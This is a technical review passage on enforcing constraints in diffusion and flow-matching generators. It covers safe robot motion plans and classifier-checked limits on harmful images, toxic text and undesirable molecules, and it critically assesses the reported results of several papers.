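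HardFlow clearly performed best, but after 50 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The other rows should be read with more caution because HardFlow's developers adapted the competing methods to flow matching themselves. The gradually tightened constraint represents both SafeDiffuser and Constrained Diffusers but follows the Constrained Diffusers algorithm, so its 0% in the maze is not a result for SafeDiffuser, which stayed clear of both obstacles in its own maze test.

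The comparison helps settle the dispute over timing. When HardFlow enforced the constraint on the arm at every step, it was still safe in all trials and reached the target slightly sooner. Projecting the noisy plan at every step with the same solver was safe in only 46% of trials. What the method corrects seems to matter more here than how early it starts. Starting too late still reduced safety, as HardFlow's safety rate fell to 84% when it enforced the constraint in only the last fifth of the steps.

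DDAT's results fit this explanation, because its correction acts on the noisy plan. With correction at every step, the hopper's survival rate was 27%, against 65% when corrections were phased in at low noise and 63% when they came only at the end. A quadcopter that had to slalom between obstacles never got through when corrections began at high noise, but succeeded in about 80% of runs with either later schedule. A noisy plan is a random sequence of states, so making it physically possible is of no use to the robot and takes the sampler to states the network was not trained on.

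Projecting noisy states is not always harmful, as the microstructure images showed. In another HardFlow test, which controlled a fluid described by Burgers' equation, projection at every step also satisfied all the constraints. It used more control energy than HardFlow (0.53 against 0.28), partly because plain projection doesn't optimize for low energy. When guidance towards low energy was added, projection used 0.36.

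### Limits on the average plan

Constrained Diffusers, by Zhang and colleagues, can limit the average of a violation measure g over many plans. Plans with room to spare can offset unsafe ones in that average, but a robot that follows an unsafe plan still crashes.

Their primal-dual algorithm adds a multiplier λ to the sampler, which sets the strength of a push away from violations:

x ← x + (β/2)·(s(x) − λ·∇g(x)) + √β·z

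λ ← max(0, λ + η·E[g(x)])

Here s is the score, z is fresh noise, β sets the sampling step size, and η sets how fast λ changes. The multiplier adjusts as the weights do in dual training, but during sampling. A second algorithm adds a quadratic penalty that grows during sampling, and a third projects every sample.

For a fixed λ, the primal-dual target is p(x)·exp(−λ·g(x)), which is a form of soft penalty. Replacing g with its positive part turns the rule into a limit on each plan, as described in the first section, but a finite λ still leaves every violation with some probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges as the number of steps goes to infinity, but HardFlow's adaptation of their method had only ten steps on the arm. That may have been too few for the multipliers to grow, which could explain part of the adaptation's poor result there.

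Zhang and colleagues criticise SafeDiffuser for solving a quadratic program at every step. That is a fair objection to the general solver but has little force against the closed-form solution. A more important difference is that they apply the barrier condition along the robot's path:

b(next waypoint) ≥ (1 − κ)·b(current waypoint)

With κ = 0.1, a robot 2 metres from a wall must still be at least 1.8 metres away at the next waypoint. The plan therefore slows the robot as it approaches the wall, which SafeDiffuser's condition on denoising does not require. The robot carries out only the first action before planning again. Zhang and colleagues use a learned model to turn waypoints into motor commands, and they assume the commands have no limits. Real motors have limits, so a robot may be unable to slow down as planned.

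### From a safe plan to a safe robot

A control experiment in *HardFlow* shows that a plan can satisfy its constraints and still fail when the robot executes it. Finished plans for a robot arm were optimised again for only the explicit cost and constraints. The new plans avoided all obstacles and satisfied the fitted equation of motion, but the arm could not reliably follow them and completed the task safely in only 4% of trials. HardFlow itself had a safety rate of 10% when λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from the model's own plan, was zero. The rate rose to 64% with a tenth of the default λ and to 100% with half of it. The constraints were the same each time, so the demonstrations evidently contain information about the arm's abilities that the fitted equation lacks.

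The obstacles in the formula may also be in the wrong place. SafeDiffuser's margin of γ = 0.01 corresponds to about 5 millimetres around a disc with a radius of one metre. If the robot's camera or map is off by 10 centimetres, a plan with b ≥ 0 at every waypoint can still hit the real obstacle. In the Waymo benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used, the recorded scenes have a collision rate of 2.8% and an off-road rate of 11.1%. Most of these cases probably come from inaccurate outlines or incomplete maps, not real accidents, so a strict rule against overlap would forbid some traffic that really occurred.

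Constraints on waypoints also leave the space between them unchecked. If two neighbouring waypoints lie half a metre apart on the edge of a disc with a radius of one metre, the straight line between them cuts about 3 centimetres into the disc. Closer waypoints or a slightly larger obstacle fix this, but neither helps when a trapped waypoint's neighbour is on the other side of the obstacle. Projected diffusion's obstacle test avoids the gap by checking whole segments.

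Moving people are harder to allow for than fixed obstacles. HardFlow takes about 4.1 seconds to plan a path through the maze, and in that time a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.7 metres. Planning for the arm takes 0.19 seconds, during which the person moves 27 centimetres. Faster planning reduces how far the person moves before the robot starts, but the robot still needs a forecast of where the person will go while it carries out the plan. If that forecast is wrong, the robot can satisfy the constraint exactly and still hit the person.

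Engineers can allow for bounded errors by enlarging every obstacle before planning. If the map may be off by 5 centimetres, the robot may stray 10 centimetres from its path and the gaps between waypoints add 3, each obstacle needs to grow by 18 centimetres. Hard enforcement is valuable because the planner adds no further error to this sum. Engineers must also account for the robot's own width, unless the constraint already covers its whole body. Large margins can block narrow passages. A robot 60 centimetres wide has only 15 centimetres to spare on each side of a 90-centimetre doorway, so an 18-centimetre margin leaves no feasible path through it.

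Xiao and colleagues leave safety between waypoints to a separate low-level controller, which applies barrier functions to the robot's actual motion. Such a controller can react to new sensor readings before the next plan is ready, but it cannot make up for a plan that leaves no room to brake. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop. If its plan takes it past a blind corner at that speed and someone steps out half a metre ahead, the controller cannot prevent the collision.

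## Harmful images, toxic text and toxic molecules: constraints that only a classifier can check

A robot's planner can calculate the distance to an obstacle, but nobody can write a formula for a harmful picture or a toxic sentence. People have to judge such outputs, or a classifier trained on people's judgements has to stand in for them. The classifier gives each output a score, usually an estimated probability of harm, and the developer chooses a limit τ. A sampler can then enforce only

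score(x) ≤ τ

The classifier can pass harmful outputs and reject harmless ones, so a hard method guarantees that every sample passes the classifier, but not that every sample is harmless.

### Harm that remains after perfect enforcement

Suppose a model generates 10,000 images, 1,000 of them harmful, and a classifier misses 2% of the harmful ones. If we discard every flagged image, about 9,020 remain (ignoring false alarms), of which 20, or 0.22%, are harmful. All the remaining images pass the classifier, so the measured violation rate is zero. An exact sampler of the model's distribution restricted to images that pass the classifier would give the same 0.22%.

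Projection and guidance instead change the 980 flagged images until their scores are low enough. Many become harmless, but some may stay harmful despite their lower scores. If one in ten is still harmful, 98 more harmful images get through, for a total of 118 in 10,000, or 1.2%. This is more than five times the rate with discarding, but the measured violation rate is still zero.

This can happen because projection stops at the limit, where the classifier is least reliable. Suppose the score equals the true severity plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limit is 0.5. Projection moves each flagged sample to a score of 0.5. If the errors there are equally likely to be positive or negative, half of the corrected samples are still too severe. Projecting to a score of 0.3 instead reduces this share to about 2%.

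A safety margin may not be enough when the sampler uses the classifier's gradient. The sampler moves against the gradient, the direction in which the score falls fastest, and changes that people can hardly see sometimes lower the score a lot. Estimating the real rate of harm requires judges that played no part in the sampling, preferably people, and they have to check many samples. If reviewers find no harm in 300 images, the true rate could still be about 1%.

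### Removing harmful images from the training data

Developers can filter out harmful images before training, which is a form of data-only exclusion. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested how well this works. They trained the same flow matching model several times on about 8 million images, all made by other image generators. The classifier LlavaGuard labelled 1.2% of these as unsafe, in nine categories that include violence, nudity, self-harm and weapons. They removed the unsafe images for one model and added copies of them for two others. Each model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts written to elicit unsafe content.

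| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (original data) | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

With harmless prompts, the training data made no measurable difference. With adversarial prompts, filtering the original data reduced unsafe outputs by about a fifth. The larger drop that Friedrich and colleagues emphasise, from 28.2% to 18.3%, starts from a dataset to which they had added copies of unsafe images. It is also misleading to describe the step from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs as a 17-fold amplification, as they do, because 16.6% of outputs are unsafe even without those images.

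The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe after training on the full dataset and 26.2% after training on a dataset of 1 million images. Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, and no consistent effect on hate or self-harm, which depend more on context.

Stricter filtering helped only a little. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only training images that four different classifiers all rated safe, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe. The rate was 23.1% with filtered images from the web instead of synthetic ones. They think the model combines individually harmless elements into harmful pictures. The models trained on synthetic scenes almost never broke a coarse rule that held throughout their data, but no prompt asked them to, whereas nine in ten of the prompts used by Friedrich and colleagues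 asked for unsafe content.

Part of the remaining risk depends on the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers. With the standard encoder CLIP, 14.7% of the filtered model's outputs were unsafe. SafeCLIP, a version trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, reduced this to 9.6%.

Filtering had little effect on image quality. FID was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without, and scores for matching the prompt and for human preference barely changed. None of these scores specifically measures whether a model can still draw legitimate but sensitive subjects, such as surgery.

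Later training partly reversed the benefit of filtering. After a further round of training on attractive images that all four classifiers rated safe, the filtered model's share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that this training made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, which raises the measured rate whatever the images show.

All these rates also depend on which classifier is used. The filtered model's rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, although with all four, more unsafe training data led to more unsafe outputs.

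It is harder to find out what developers actually filter, and Friedrich and colleagues call for more openness about it. They tested 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat while self-harm and hate increased, which would fit with developers filtering sexual material and little else. But newer models also produce more realistic images, so the trend does not prove that filtering weakened.

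### Steering away from harmful samples

Safety guidance acts during sampling and leaves the trained network unchanged. In its simplest form, negative prompting, the sampler runs the network with a description of the unwanted content and moves away from the result. Written for the clean estimate, the formula in *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) is

D(xₜ, prompt) − λ·(D(xₜ, unwanted) − D(xₜ))

A fixed λ treats all images alike, whether or not they are turning out harmful. The right strength follows from a short calculation. Let π be the probability that the finished sample will be harmful, given the noisy state xₜ. The clean estimate is an average over harmful and harmless samples, so

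D = (1 − π)·D_safe + π·D_unsafe

Solving for the estimate we want gives

D_safe = D + (π/(1 − π))·(D − D_unsafe)

For example, suppose a feature equals 1 in harmful images and 0 in harmless ones, and π is 0.2. Then D is 0.2, the weight is 0.25, and D_safe is 0.2 + 0.25·(0.2 − 1) = 0, as it should be. With exact values of π and D_unsafe, this formula would give the correct sampler for the constrained distribution.

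*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds a sampler on this relation. The sampler estimates D_unsafe from a negation set of examples to avoid, such as unsafe or copyrighted images. The paper reports state-of-the-art safety on large datasets such as CoPro, and sampling that takes less computation than existing methods.

In practice, this is still soft enforcement. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) explains that the exact weight is impractical to compute because it would require comparing the noisy state with most of the training set at every step. The negation set also covers only the kinds of harm that someone has collected examples of. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which adapts this approach to text, points out that the method also assumes harmful data are much rarer than safe data.

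Estimating π during sampling is also risky. The weight is 49 at π = 0.98 and 99 at π = 0.99, so an error of one percentage point in this range roughly doubles the push. *Concept Removal Guidance* makes this criticism of Dynamic Negative Guidance, an earlier method that uses an estimate of π to adjust its strength.

A trained detector can also supply the gradient. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) does this for flow matching models, using, for example, a nudity detector. It multiplies the gradient by t/(1 − t), where t runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (finished image), so the factor is 9 at t = 0.9 and 0.11 at t = 0.1. The push therefore fades towards the end, unlike that of a diffusion bridge, so it cannot guarantee where the sample ends. Harmless prompts gave almost the same images as without the method. With toxic prompts, stronger guidance suppressed more unsafe content but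 made the images less faithful.

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adjust the prompt's embedding (the numbers that represent it) rather than the image. They measured a different success rate for an existing defence than its developers had, because they used a harder version of the same set of adversarial prompts. Success rates can therefore be compared only between methods tested on the same prompts.

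Users can remove safeguards from openly released models, and Friedrich and colleagues consider measures taken during training more durable for that reason.

### A copyrighted mouse

Zampini and colleagues tried a stronger correction in an early version of their paper. The constraint was that a cartoon image must not show Mickey Mouse. They fine-tuned an image model and a classifier on 8,000 pictures of Mickey and of Jerry from *Tom and Jerry*, and labelled only Mickey as protected.

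The correction adjusts the latent code through the decoder, as in the porosity test, but a classifier replaces the pixel count. The classifier describes each image by 512 features, which the method reduces to two dimensions in which the characters form separate clusters. If, early in sampling, an image looks likely to become Mickey, the method moves it towards the centre of the Jerry cluster until it is close enough. Sampling then continues without further intervention.

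The model drew Mickey in 33% of images despite instructions to avoid him, and the correction reduced this to 10%. FID rose slightly, from 61.2 to 65.1, and the images changed mostly around the figure.

Unlike the porosity test, this one doesn't end with an exact projection, so the method reduces failures but can't guarantee that none remain. Zampini and colleagues say the remaining 10% is in line with the classifier's accuracy. If so, checking the finished images with the same classifier would miss many failures. Some may also have appeared after the correction stopped, and a final check could catch those.

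The test also shows that the rule a classifier checks can be very different from the rule people care about. Jerry is also copyrighted, so an image that fully meets this constraint could still infringe copyright.

### Toxic text

Text diffusion models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a common version, the noising process replaces more and more tokens with a mask, and the network learns to fill them in. At each step, the network produces a table with the probability of every possible token at every position.

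Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, project this table. The constraint is that a toxicity classifier must score the most likely text at or below τ. After a denoising step produces a table x′, the method looks for the table y that minimises

KL(x′ ‖ y) + λ·v(y) + (μ/2)·v(y)²

where v is the amount by which the score exceeds τ. The solver raises λ and μ until the violation disappears. Choosing the most likely token is a jump with no useful gradient, so the solver uses a smooth approximation of that choice.

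Suppose the network assigns a probability of 60% to an insult at some position and 40% to a neutral word. To make the neutral word more likely, the projection has to shift the split just past 50:50, which gives a divergence of 0.02. If the insult's probability were 90%, the divergence would be 0.37, about 18 times as much. The projection therefore tends to replace words that were only slightly more likely than an alternative.

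Cardei and colleagues tested this on 1,000 continuations of toxic prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model, and lower is better. The times come from a different test with longer texts.

| Limit τ | Violations before | Violations after | Mean perplexity | Mean time (s) | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | not applicable | not applicable | 46.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
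| 0.75 | 17.2% | 0% | 54.9 | 64 | 9.6 |
| 0.50 | 23.2% | 0% | 59.4 | 231 | 9.6 |
| 0.25 | 32.1% | 0% | 61.6 | 401 | 9.7 |

PPLM, a soft method, steers the language model GPT-2 with a classifier's gradient. At the strictest limit, it reduced violations only from 33.2% to 16.1% and more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity.

The zeros in the table show that the solver satisfied the constraint, but not that the texts are harmless, because the sampler optimised against the same classifier that scored the results. PPLM used a different classifier, so the comparison favours the projection. Human ratings, or scores from a classifier that the sampler never used, would be better evidence.

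The theory doesn't settle this either. The main theorem bounds the distance to the feasible set after each step, provided the set's shape is smooth enough. Its proof wrongly assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same gradient as a squared Euclidean distance. Even a correct proof would cover only the feasible set as defined by the classifier.

The mean times are much longer than the medians because a few difficult texts take up most of the computation. Discarding toxic texts and trying again might be better. At a violation rate of 32.1%, this takes an average of about 1.5 attempts, or roughly 7 seconds, compared with 401 seconds for projection. It would take longer for prompts that nearly always lead to toxic text, and longer texts may fail more often. But discarding does not search for texts that the classifier misjudges. Cardei and colleagues did not include discarding in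 their comparison.

They did test two rules that a program can check exactly. When the model had to state how often a letter occurs in a word, projection reduced the error rate from 54.5% to zero. When a sentence had to contain a given word at a given position, projection reduced the error rate from 97.5% to zero. Because these checks are exact, zero means that none of the tested outputs broke the rule. In the first task, however, an external program counted the letters and the projection only inserted the answer.

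### Toxic molecules and molecules that are hard to make

A molecule can also be written as a string of symbols, so similar methods apply in drug design. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* calls a molecule non-toxic if it passes five of the BRENK filters, a list of chemical groups that drug designers try to avoid. Unlike a trained classifier, these filters match fixed patterns, which the program RDKit can detect exactly. A sixth rule excludes molecules found in the training data.

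When a filter detects a forbidden group, the method applies a set of edits to remove it. For example, it replaces a triple bond with a double or single bond. It enlarges a three-atom ring, or breaks the ring open if enlarging it fails.

| Rule | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|
| No aldehydes | 11.3% | 0% |
| No three-atom rings with an atom other than carbon | 16.9% | 0% |
| No imines (carbon–nitrogen double bonds) | 10.9% | 0% |
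| No triple bonds | 8.0% | 0% |
| No isolated carbon–carbon double bonds | 11.1% | 0% |
| Not in the training data | 70.8% | 1.4% |

The number of molecules that met all the requirements rose from about 132 to 474 per test run. But the filters are only a rough guide to toxicity. Methanol is poisonous but contains none of the five groups. Ethinylestradiol, the oestrogen in many contraceptive pills, would fail because it has a triple bond. The method also corrects only the five most frequent of the many groups on the BRENK list.

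Cardei and colleagues used a learned model to constrain a different property, how hard a molecule is to synthesise. RDKit calculates a score for this, but the score has no gradient. They therefore trained a language model to predict the score, used its predictions to correct the molecules, and measured the results with a separate program. At a strict limit of 3.0, the share of valid molecules that broke the limit fell from 89.4% to zero. The number of valid molecules also fell, from 895 to 353, because more of the generated strings did not describe a possible molecule, but the number that were both valid and within the limit rose from about 95 to 353. At a limit of 3.5, that number rose from about 107 to 863.

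This is better evidence than the toxicity result because a separate program, RDKit, did the scoring. The scores are still not fully independent, since the language model was trained on RDKit's scores. The test therefore shows that the language model's errors in approximating those scores had little effect, but not that chemists could easily make the molecules.

*Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models* describes a way to rule out such errors by using the learned judge for the gradient but correcting the sample until it passes the original test. If the solver finds a sample that passes, the guarantee doesn't depend on the learned judge's accuracy. This works for synthesis scores and chemical patterns because a program can run the original test thousands of times. For toxic text, the original test is a person's judgement, which is too slow to use at every step.
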